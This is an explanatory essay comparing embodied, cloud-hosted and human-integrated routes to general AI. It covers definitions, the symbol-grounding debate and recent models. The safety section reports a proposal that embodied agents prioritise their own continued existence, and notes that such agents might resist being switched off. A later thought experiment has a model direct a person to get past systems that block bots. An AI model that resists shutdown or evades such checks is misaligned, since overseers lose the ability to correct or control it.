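# Embodied, cloud-hosted and human-integrated routes to general AI

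## What the three routes are, and what counts as general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about how to define it and whether any system has reached it. Three routes might lead to AGI. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a body it controls, such as a robot arm or a humanoid. Cloud-hosted AI, which some writers call disembodied, runs in data centers and acts only through text, code and networks. In human-machine integration, a person and an AI work as one system, connected through ordinary screens, wearables or brain implants.

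### One system for each route

GPT-6 Astra, the language model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a cloud-hosted system. OpenAI sells access through ChatGPT and through developer services run by OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Astra acts by operating software to fill in forms, edit spreadsheets, and write and run code. The cloud-hosted route needs chips and electricity to grow. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which AI models run) at one site in Texas.

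Reflex, a robot from a Brooklyn company of the same name, is an example of the embodied route. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a two-metre machine with multi-jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Engineers can copy its software to any number of robots, but each robot works in one place at a time, so this route grows only as fast as people build and maintain more machines. The machines are getting cheaper: a humanoid cost a New York University laboratory around $1m in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent costs about $50,000 today.

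A lawyer who drafts with Astra through Harvey, a company that develops AI for legal work, is an example of human-machine integration. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Harvey's head of applied research, who said that in early testing the model identified unsupported assumptions and turned gaps in a document into proposed drafting positions. The lawyer still has to read those proposals, choose among them and take responsibility for the result. The lawyer's time is the scarce input, because nobody can copy it. A brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain or writes to it) would connect person and machine more closely, but it would still take up the person's time.

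Real systems mix the three routes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve that used both robots and a data center. Physical robot arms called on Astra for instructions and had to stand three bottles upright. With the better of two sets of control software, the arms succeeded in all 10 attempts, which took a median of four minutes and cost an average of $12.72 each in AI processing.

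A home robot can also rely on a remote worker. 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025. When NEO does not know how to do a chore, its owner can arrange for a 1X employee to control it remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. A NEO that folds shirts this way has a body, but its output depends on the employee's working hours. For this reason, asking which input a product will run out of first (chips, robots or people's time) is usually more informative than asking which of the three labels fits it.

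### Embodiment, grounding and Moravec's paradox

Embodiment means having a body through which to sense and act. In cognitive science it is also the name of a family of theories about how bodies shape thought. According to the weaker versions, a person's body influences perception, memory and reasoning, while according to the stronger ones, the body is itself part of the thinking. The difference matters for AI because if the body only influences thinking, something else might substitute for it, and a machine could then acquire the same abilities without a body. The body would be harder to do without if it is part of the thinking.

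Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for, corrected by feedback from something outside the symbols. A child can learn the word "hot" from other words, but touching a stove will correct a mistake that the child couldn't discover from a dictionary. The symbol grounding argument holds that a system trained on symbols alone never connects them to the things they stand for.

Grounding and embodiment don't always occur together, though. A factory arm that replays one fixed motion has a body but almost no grounding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing a maze-like computer game with guards and moving patrols. Astra wrote a small program to compare its predictions with what the game then displayed. It therefore got feedback from outside its own symbols without having a body. It is much less clear whether such feedback can teach a system about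 weight, heat or friction.

Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that natural selection has been refining seeing and moving for far longer than abstract thought, which it has worked on for perhaps less than 100,000 years. Engineers therefore have more to reproduce when they build the older skills. People also underrate the difficulty because they perform these skills without conscious effort.

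Some results from 2026 look like a new example of the paradox. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. In November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Laurente-Ticong reports that neither it nor the eight other models tested got any laundry into the washing machine. All nine earned full marks for moving the robot through a warehouse, though a separate controller kept it balanced. The paradox's claim about mobility has therefore held up less well than the laundry result alone would suggest.

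The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the paradox itself. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on and cannot predict which problems will turn out to be hard. He has a point, because a fair comparison would need similar effort and similar amounts of data on both sides, and the amounts of data have never been similar.

### How the two kinds of model are trained

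A general language model, such as Astra, starts as a network of numerical weights with no useful content. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. Alignment training then pushes the model towards doing what its users intend. OpenAI lists all three stages for Astra, and Fried adds that other models had a significant role in supervising the training, a first for the company.

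A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces movements for a robot. Its developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then collect demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a chore while a computer records the camera images, the instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and the robot's movements. The model then learns to predict those movements from the images and the instruction. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided each dimension of the arm's motion into 256 steps and wrote the steps as tokens, so the network could predict a movement the same way it predicts a word. In use, the motors carry out the predicted movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model predicts the next movement.

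Both methods are largely imitation. People wrote most of the text on the internet for their own purposes, long before anyone trained a model on it, but somebody has to produce each robot demonstration deliberately, in roughly real time, on an existing robot. The embodied route therefore requires people's time as well as hardware, at least while robots learn this way.

There is also a way to skip the demonstrations. Engineers can connect a general language model to a robot through a harness, meaning the software that gives a model images, tools, memory and a way to issue commands. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, which OpenAI did not design for the physical world, worked out how to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. (One painting is weak evidence about how reliably it would do anything else.)

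### Definitions with and without a body

The dispute over the routes is partly about what "general" means. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviews nine definitions and proposes its own scale. A system reaches the level of "Competent AGI" when it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper counts physical ability as making a system more general but does not require it. It also allows that a machine might need a body to learn some of what it must know. These positions are compatible, because a system could need a body to learn tasks that are not themselves physical.

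To pass the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which requires a robot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a variant, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, among the five tasks he proposed in 2022 as a benchmark for AGI. Morris and colleagues single it out as the one that requires a body. But Marcus asked for only three of the five, and a data-center system could pass with the others, which are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), by contrast, sets out levels for robots, modeled on those for self-driving cars, and even the lowest level requires a body sturdy enough for the robot's task.

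The weight a definition gives to physical skill can matter as much as whether it includes it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth 10%, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six broad abilities in one version of the theory that the ten leave out, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and psychomotor skill.

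*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and arrives somewhere very different. It scores a system's generality as

$$G = 0.5 \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5 \cdot g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

where the first term averages four domains: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Each of these carries one eighth of the total, and sensorimotor ability alone carries half. Software with perfect reasoning and no physical skill would score 0.5 here, while the same lack would cost it nothing on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use. *LAPITHS* justifies the split by the importance of the body in human cognition, but this does not lead to one half in particular, and equal tenths are a choice too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, whereas the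 people who adapt it to machines choose the tests, the weights and the pass mark, and should disclose those choices.

Google DeepMind's position has shifted a little. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *Levels of AGI* that shares three of its authors, lists ten mental faculties. One of them now includes motor control, defined as controlling "a body or robotic actuators", alongside controlling a computer. The paper only mentions touch and smell, because their importance for intelligent behavior remains unclear. How much a system's score would drop for lacking a body depends on how evaluators combine the scores within a faculty, which the paper does not specify.

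### The "AGI era" remark

Astra's release brought these ambiguities into the news. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and, as Fried reported, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no such formal claim. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said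 much the same days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Read literally, this includes nursing, plumbing and construction, so a system confined to computers could qualify only if computer work makes up more than half of all economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

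ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, declined to call Astra AGI even though the model nearly saturated the benchmark under one of two harnesses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The definition seems to include physical skills such as riding a bicycle, but ARC Prize did not cite Astra's lack of a body as a reason for its decision, and adding a robot arm would not have changed it.

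The same model scored very differently under the two harnesses, which raises a further difficulty. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the harness counts, a robot arm connected through it presumably counts too, and whether Astra "has a body" depends on what someone has connected to it. Burnell and colleagues also want the human participants to have the same tools as the AI. A cloud-hosted system would then be compared with a person using software, which is already a loose form of human-machine integration.

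### Four questions

Arguments about the three routes tend to run four questions together.

*Is a body necessary?* The claim that general intelligence requires a body applies to every possible system. A single data-center system with the full range of human cognitive abilities would refute it, but the failures of current models cannot prove it. Some advocates of embodiment accept that machines without bodies already match people at particular intellectual tasks, but hold that general intelligence cannot emerge without a body. If the definition of AGI includes physical tasks, the answer is yes by definition, and we learn nothing about how minds work.

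A body might help an AI system a great deal without being necessary. How much it helps may also depend on the task. For example, it might help with cooking but not with algebra. Experiments can provide evidence on this. Researchers could train two systems alike, let only one of them act in the physical world, and compare them on the same tasks.

Which route reaches general AI first depends as much on the supply of chips, robots and demonstrations as on the difficulty of the problem. It also depends on how general AI is defined, since a cloud-hosted system could reach "Competent AGI" years before any robot passes the coffee test.

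*Which route matters most for the economy and for safety?* Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A robot that could only clean hotel rooms would not be AGI under any of these definitions, but if it worked reliably, it could still transform a large occupation. An AI system can also be seriously dangerous without a body. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried explains that this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

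## The case that general intelligence needs a body

The claim that general intelligence needs a body has at least four versions. The first is that the body is part of thinking itself. The second is that symbols get their meaning only through sensing and acting. The third is that intelligence can develop only through bodily interaction with the world. The fourth is that only success in the physical world would convince people that a machine is generally intelligent. Many advocates defend several of these at once, but each rests on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

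### The body as part of thinking

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in 1967 and developed its argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers at the time were trying to write down common sense as facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that a program would also need rules for deciding which facts matter in a given situation, then more rules for deciding when to use those, and so on without end. People avoid this regress, he thought, because their bodies, skills and needs make some things stand out before they start reasoning. For example, people see a chair as something to sit on because they get tired and their knees bend in a way that lets them sit.

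In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that a creature and its world take shape together through what the creature can sense and do, a process they called enaction. They denied that thinking consists of building an inner picture of a world already divided into things. Their main example is color, since the colors a creature sees depend on its eyes and nervous system as well as on the light. Pigeons, for instance, probably see color differences that people have no names for.

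The argument's first premise is that thinking means coping skillfully with a world that matters to the thinker. The second is that only a creature with a body, with its own senses and needs, has such a world. If both are true, a system without a body doesn't think, however good its answers are. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which already contains most of the conclusion and which people who define intelligence by results have little reason to accept. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, because someone who holds the view can accept any score and still deny that the system is thinking.

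Dreyfus predicted that programs made of explicit rules would not acquire common sense, and he was largely right. But nobody writes rules of relevance into a language model. The model learns from text what tends to matter in a situation, and it isn't obvious that the regress applies to this way of learning.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He begins by defining a symbol system as a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules refer only to the tokens' shapes, yet people can interpret the whole system as being about something.

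Harnad then argues that this meaning comes from the people doing the interpreting. A book about horses means something to its readers, but nothing in the book connects the word "horse" to a horse. He supports this with the Chinese Room (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle imagined himself following a rulebook to answer Chinese messages in Chinese. His replies might pass for a native speaker's, but he would understand none of them.

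Harnad gives the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more words to look up. He considers this difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar because they already know a language and have experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who has no way to connect the words to anything but other words. He thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind faces this same task.

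So at least some symbols have to get their meaning from something that isn't a symbol. Harnad proposes that this happens in stages. The senses first produce inner copies of what they receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which are enough to tell two horses apart. The system then learns to filter these copies for the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from words alone, as a horse with stripes, and the new word gets its grounding from the other two. Somebody who has never seen a zebra could then recognize one.

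*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and looks for a minimal set that is enough to define all the rest. Only the words in such a set need a direct connection to the world, so the requirement is more modest than it first appears.

As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Symbols that connect only to other symbols mean nothing to the system that uses them.
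2. General intelligence requires symbols that mean something to the system itself.
3. Only sensing and acting can connect symbols to the things they stand for.
4. Therefore general intelligence requires sensing and acting.

The dictionary example supports premise 1 by showing that help has to come from outside the circle of words. It doesn't support premise 3, which matters more to the question of bodies, because it doesn't show that a body has to supply that help. Harnad himself proposes learning the filters with a neural network that receives sensory images, gets feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly. Engineers now train image classifiers in much the same way, in data centers, on photographs that other people took. According to the 2008 dictionary paper, people may also have some of their grounding innately, so an individual needn't acquire all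 of it through experience.

Harnad would probably answer that a classifier is only a small part of what he asked for. His test requires a system to discriminate, identify and describe *all* the objects and events its symbols refer to. He also rejected building a complete symbol system first and adding a camera afterwards. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had suggested that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way", and Harnad replied that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

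*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts that Searle considered adding cameras and microphones to the Chinese room and concluded that they would supply "just more Chinese". If he is right, a robot's sensor readings are more symbols to process, and a body doesn't solve the symbol grounding problem. People who cite Searle and Harnad together therefore have to reject this part of Searle's argument if they want Harnad's solution.

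### Whether the dictionary argument covers language models

Harnad's 1990 argument was about classical AI, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine and recombine according to a formal syntax. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also states that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, while Searle aimed his at both kinds. A language model is a neural network, so Harnad's argument as written doesn't cover it.

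However, the argument is easy to adapt to language models. A model trained only on text receives tokens without the things they refer to, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that this raises an analogous problem. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a clever octopus taps the line. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. Bender and Koller claim that it will never learn what the words mean, because it has never seen anything the two people talk about. They expected the octopus to be found out when one of them, facing an angry bear, asked how to make a weapon from some sticks. Language models now answer such questions readily, so the prediction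 of visible failure now looks wrong. The remaining claim is that a system could give all the right answers without knowing what the words mean.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do. He still holds that it lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", but suggests that regularities in language that emerge only at very large scale may partly make up for this. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues instead that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large bodies of text somehow mirror the world that people wrote about. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on the question.

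Much of this debate concerns models that learn from text alone. Current general models also train on images, which gives them at least some of the sensory input Harnad wanted, though not the ability to act.

### Intelligence from the bottom up

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, like Moravec, argued from evolutionary time in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that moving around and reacting to a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and expert reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do this.

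Brooks built robots on this principle. In one of them, the lowest layer of control only avoided obstacles. Once that worked in real rooms, he added a second layer that made the robot wander, and then a third that made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept running underneath. No part of the robot held a complete map of the room, so it used its sensors whenever it needed information about its surroundings. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks named embodiment and situatedness as the two cornerstones of this approach. Situatedness means that a robot deals directly with its current surroundings rather than with an abstract description of them.

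Brooks argues that perceiving and moving are harder than reasoning, and that reasoning has to be built on top of them. He concludes that engineers who start with reasoning will not reach general intelligence. The conclusion depends mainly on the claim about order, since without it a machine might acquire reasoning first, or acquire only reasoning. Language models, which do expert mathematics but fail at laundry, seem to have done roughly that. This fits what Brooks said about difficulty but is evidence against what he said about order. Someone who agrees with Brooks can still say that the mathematics isn't *general* intelligence, but then has to explain what is missing and why only a body could provide it.

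Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, cite experimental evidence that acting matters for development. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things without controlling them. Paolo and colleagues report that only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. More precisely, the passive kittens could not guide their movements by sight, for example by stretching out their paws as a surface approached. The experiment is good evidence that an animal needs to move to learn to coordinate seeing and moving, but much weaker evidence that a system needs to move to learn law or chemistry.

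The newest form of the developmental claim comes from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers held in August 2025. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role in general intelligence. The only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also see a clear evolutionary continuity between the complex behavior of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behavior of people, which suggests that human intelligence is an extension of bodily intelligence. They hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient.

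The fact that every known intelligence has a body is a weak reason to think that intelligence needs one. Every known intelligence also has cells and a metabolism, and few people think that AGI needs those. Natural selection works on organisms that survive and reproduce, so any intelligence it produces will have a body, whether or not intelligence requires one.

Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that because human intelligence is a sample of one, anyone who studies it has to separate what every general intelligence would need from what this example happens to have. Bakshi counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. Applying this test to bodies requires explaining what a body contributes that nothing else could. The evolutionary record doesn't provide that explanation, so the evolutionary argument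 has to rely on the arguments about meaning or development.

Fellous and colleagues also define an embodied system broadly, as any physical, biological or simulated system that has sensors and actuators and exchanges feedback with an environment. A simulated animal in a simulated forest would qualify, and it could run in a data center. Even a proof that general AI needs embodiment in this sense would therefore not show that it needs robots.

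### A body as the only convincing test

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give several reasons for thinking AGI requires a body. One is that language interprets reality and leaves most of it out. A system asked why a banana is safe to eat can mention its color, but the explanation eventually relies on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. Another is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A route through a building is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor strong enough, which depends on whether the traveler is the size of a child or a truck.

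Their more original argument starts from the lack of any generally accepted objective test of AGI, which means that recognition will depend on a consensus among experts. Neither superhuman chess nor high marks in law exams produced that consensus. Text-based tests of common sense would persuade more people, but they leave out most of the difficulty of real situations, which are unpredictable, happen in real time and never repeat exactly. They conclude that most discerning AI researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI successfully controls a robot in live, uncontrolled interactions over an extended period.

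This argument depends mainly on the prediction that nothing less than a robot will persuade the experts. The reactions to Astra partly tested that prediction. The executives who announced AGI did not need a robot to persuade them, but they have a commercial interest in announcing it and are not the skeptical researchers Tan and Jaiswal had in mind. ARC Prize withheld the label because its games are unlike the real world, which is close to Tan and Jaiswal's complaint about artificial tests, but its reason was not the lack of a body.

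Even if the prediction is correct, it concerns what would count as good evidence. A system could be generally intelligent for years before anyone connected it to a robot. The test also excludes too much. A person with near-total paralysis could not carry out everyday physical tasks, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. (A defender can reply that she has a living body and senses, which is true, but then the argument has moved from the test back to meaning or development.)

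### How much body the recent versions require

The three most prominent restatements of the past few years differ widely in what they would accept as a body.

Paolo and colleagues, who work at Huawei, call embodied AI the "necessary next step" towards general AI. They object that language models don't revise what they know through their own experience after training, and have no stake in whether their statements are true. An embodied agent would act, observe the consequences and keep learning. But they count anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment as embodied, including an intelligent router in a telephone network that senses traffic and adapts to it. They also think future personal assistants built on language models might qualify, as agents embodied in a world of symbols. All of these would usually be classed as cloud-hosted or networked software. The argument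 is really for continual learning through interaction, and someone who expects general AI to arrive first in data centers could agree with most of it.

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, defines an AGI as needing to solve problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. He argues that symbols can't fully represent such problems. People can play a complete game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Researchers have recovered the state of an Othello board from inside a model trained only on lists of moves, and others have taken this as a sign that language models learn a representation of the world. Spiegel replies that the moves completely determine the state of the board, but we have no reason to think that descriptions determine the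 state of the physical world.

He conjectures that language models instead memorize extremely abstract rules about how symbols behave. A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because she knows how big fridges and apples are. A model could reject it without knowing anything about size, by learning from enough text that "fridge" and "apple" don't occur in that arrangement. He thinks adding pictures and robot movements doesn't fix this if engineers train a separate module for each and join them afterwards. He would rather have one system for all perception and one for all action, though he accepts that this would be less efficient and might not be worthwhile.

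The argument from untying knots succeeds only by definition. The conjecture about memorized rules is more interesting because researchers can test its implication that models should fail when a physical question differs enough from anything in their training text. Spiegel also limits his conclusion, saying the multimodal strategy is sure to fail "in the near term".

The third restatement appeared in the journal *Neuron* on April 1, 2026, from a group led by the University of Southern California with members at UCLA and Google DeepMind. The preprint, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes external embodiment, or interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, the body's own states and drives. UCLA Health lists fatigue, uncertainty and physiological need among these internal states. People use these signals constantly.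 When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the host works out what the guest wants, locates her own body relative to the salt, and plans a hand movement. The lead author, Akila Kadambi, contrasts this with AI systems that treat the question as statistical pattern matching.

*Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports one of the failures the group cites. People easily recognize a walking person from a few moving dots, whereas AI systems have mistaken the dots for constellations. This gap is real, but it may be due more to training data than to the lack of a body, since few people have reason to post moving-dot figures online. To show that the lack of a body explains the gap, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar systems with and without internal states.

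The group's most distinctive claim is about safety. In Kadambi's words, current systems "have no built-in costs or disincentives". An animal has to keep its internal state stable and estimate risks to itself, which restrains its behavior. An AI with something similar might admit uncertainty or look for more information instead of guessing confidently. The argument is plausible for uncertainty but less clear for self-preservation, because a system that protects its own stability could also have a reason to resist being switched off. Paolo and colleagues go further and want embodied agents to prioritize their own continued existence, along with their ties to people. Animals can become aggressive when their survival is at stake, so the safety of such agents would depend heavily on those ties.

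Kadambi's group wants systems that simulate the regulatory role of internal states, but it does not ask engineers to copy human neurobiology. Software could simulate that role without a robot.

### The weaker claim: text is too thin

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the image collection ImageNet, mainly argue that text carries too little information about the physical world and that models must learn from richer data such as images and video. Li has called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Both are often counted among the advocates of embodiment, but their main claim is weaker than the claim that general intelligence needs a body. Tan and Jaiswal, who do think a body is necessary, note that LeCun's work on world models barely mentions embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI.

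LeCun supports the claim with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibers, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second, or 2 megabytes a second in total. This gives

$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/hour} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

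A text corpus of 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes alone as a large language model does from all its training text. A person reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to read it all. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from the senses, and that a system limited to text can't match human knowledge.

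The result depends on the assumed rate. In a 2024 version, LeCun assumed each fiber carries ten bytes a second and got about 10¹⁵ bytes.

A more serious objection is that most of the visual stream is redundant. A child's view barely changes from one tenth of a second to the next, and she spends much of her first year looking at the same few rooms. If 99% of the stream were redundant (an illustrative figure), about 10¹² bytes would remain, roughly a hundredth of the text corpus. Text is also redundant, but people write mostly to tell readers things they don't already know.

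LeCun accepts that vision is highly redundant but thinks this helps learning. A model that learns by predicting missing parts of its input can succeed only if the parts depend on one another, and a stream with no redundancy would look like noise. He is right, but the same dependence means that each additional second of video teaches the model less than its size in bytes suggests. The number of bytes a child sees or a model reads is therefore a poor guide to how much either learns from them. Better evidence comes from what blind people know about the visible world and from comparisons between models trained with and without images.

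Even if LeCun is right, a model may need only recordings. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so in about half an hour the site receives as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake (16,000), and a data center can store and process all of it. But video leaves out what the child learns by acting. A clip of a woman lifting a suitcase doesn't record how heavy it felt, or what would have happened if she had taken it by the other handle.

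## The case that software in data centers gets there first

Two claims support the data-center route. The philosophical claim is that a system can be generally intelligent without a body. The practical claim is a forecast that software will get most of the way to general AI before robots do, and that people will then apply it to robots. Either could be true without the other. Even if a body is unnecessary, robots might reach general AI first because they turn out to be easier to train. Software could also get most of the way first even if the last part required a body.

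### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but deny that this connection requires a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and argue that grounding requires only a reality outside the symbols, which can be a computer system. For example, when a program deletes a file and then searches for it, the program's own symbols don't determine the result.

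They define intelligence as having four properties, which they drew from five published definitions by psychologists and computer scientists. For each property, they ask what a system would need in order to have it.

- *Motivation* means preferring some states to others and working towards them. A model that only predicts symbols has no such preferences, so they have to come from outside, through grounding. Some biologists and neuroscientists tie motivation to an organism's survival. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that a hard enough goal in a digital environment could replace it.
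- *Prediction* doesn't even need grounding. Language models already predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- *Understanding causality* needs interaction. A system finds out what causes what by acting, observing what changes and acting again. The environment has to follow consistent rules, but it needn't be physical.
- *Learning from experience* needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a way to reach more of the good ones. The first is grounding again, for instance through people's ratings of a model's answers. For the second, Ma and Narayanan point to programs that became superhuman at chess and Go through trial and error.

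Their thought experiment puts the four together. A language model runs on a server, where it keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Its goal is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes or charge for access to small programs, compare what each activity earns, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past systems that block bots. She acts only on the model's instructions and contributes no ideas. (Ma and Narayanan also assume that computing is essentially free, which makes it much easier to turn a profit.)

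How much this proves depends on how one defines a body and intelligence. Under the broad definitions of Fellous et al. and Paolo et al., the money-making agent already has a body, so the disagreement with Ma and Narayanan is mostly about terminology. Spiegel, who requires a physical body, would instead reject Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence because it doesn't require solving physical problems.

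Their definition also leaves out breadth. A program that learns Go by playing can only play Go, yet it arguably has all four properties: it ranks positions, predicts replies, discovers what its moves lead to and improves with experience. Even if each property is possible without a body, a single bodiless system might not be able to have all of them across the full range of human cognitive tasks.

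Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because it is so hard to build a simulated environment that is complex and consistent enough. So a reader could accept their whole argument and still expect robots to get there first. The concession fits oddly with their own example of the money-making agent, which works on the internet and so doesn't need a simulated environment. It is more convincing for physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects fall or slide. They think software could in principle learn this from images and sound, but accept that a body may be the only practical way to learn it.

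### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), originally a lecture given in January 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers challenges the claim that a being can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. To refute this claim, he needs to show only that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery.

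The idea goes back at least to the eleventh century, when Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his sight covered and his limbs held apart so they couldn't feel each other. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses he isn't using. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system without any senses, which judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

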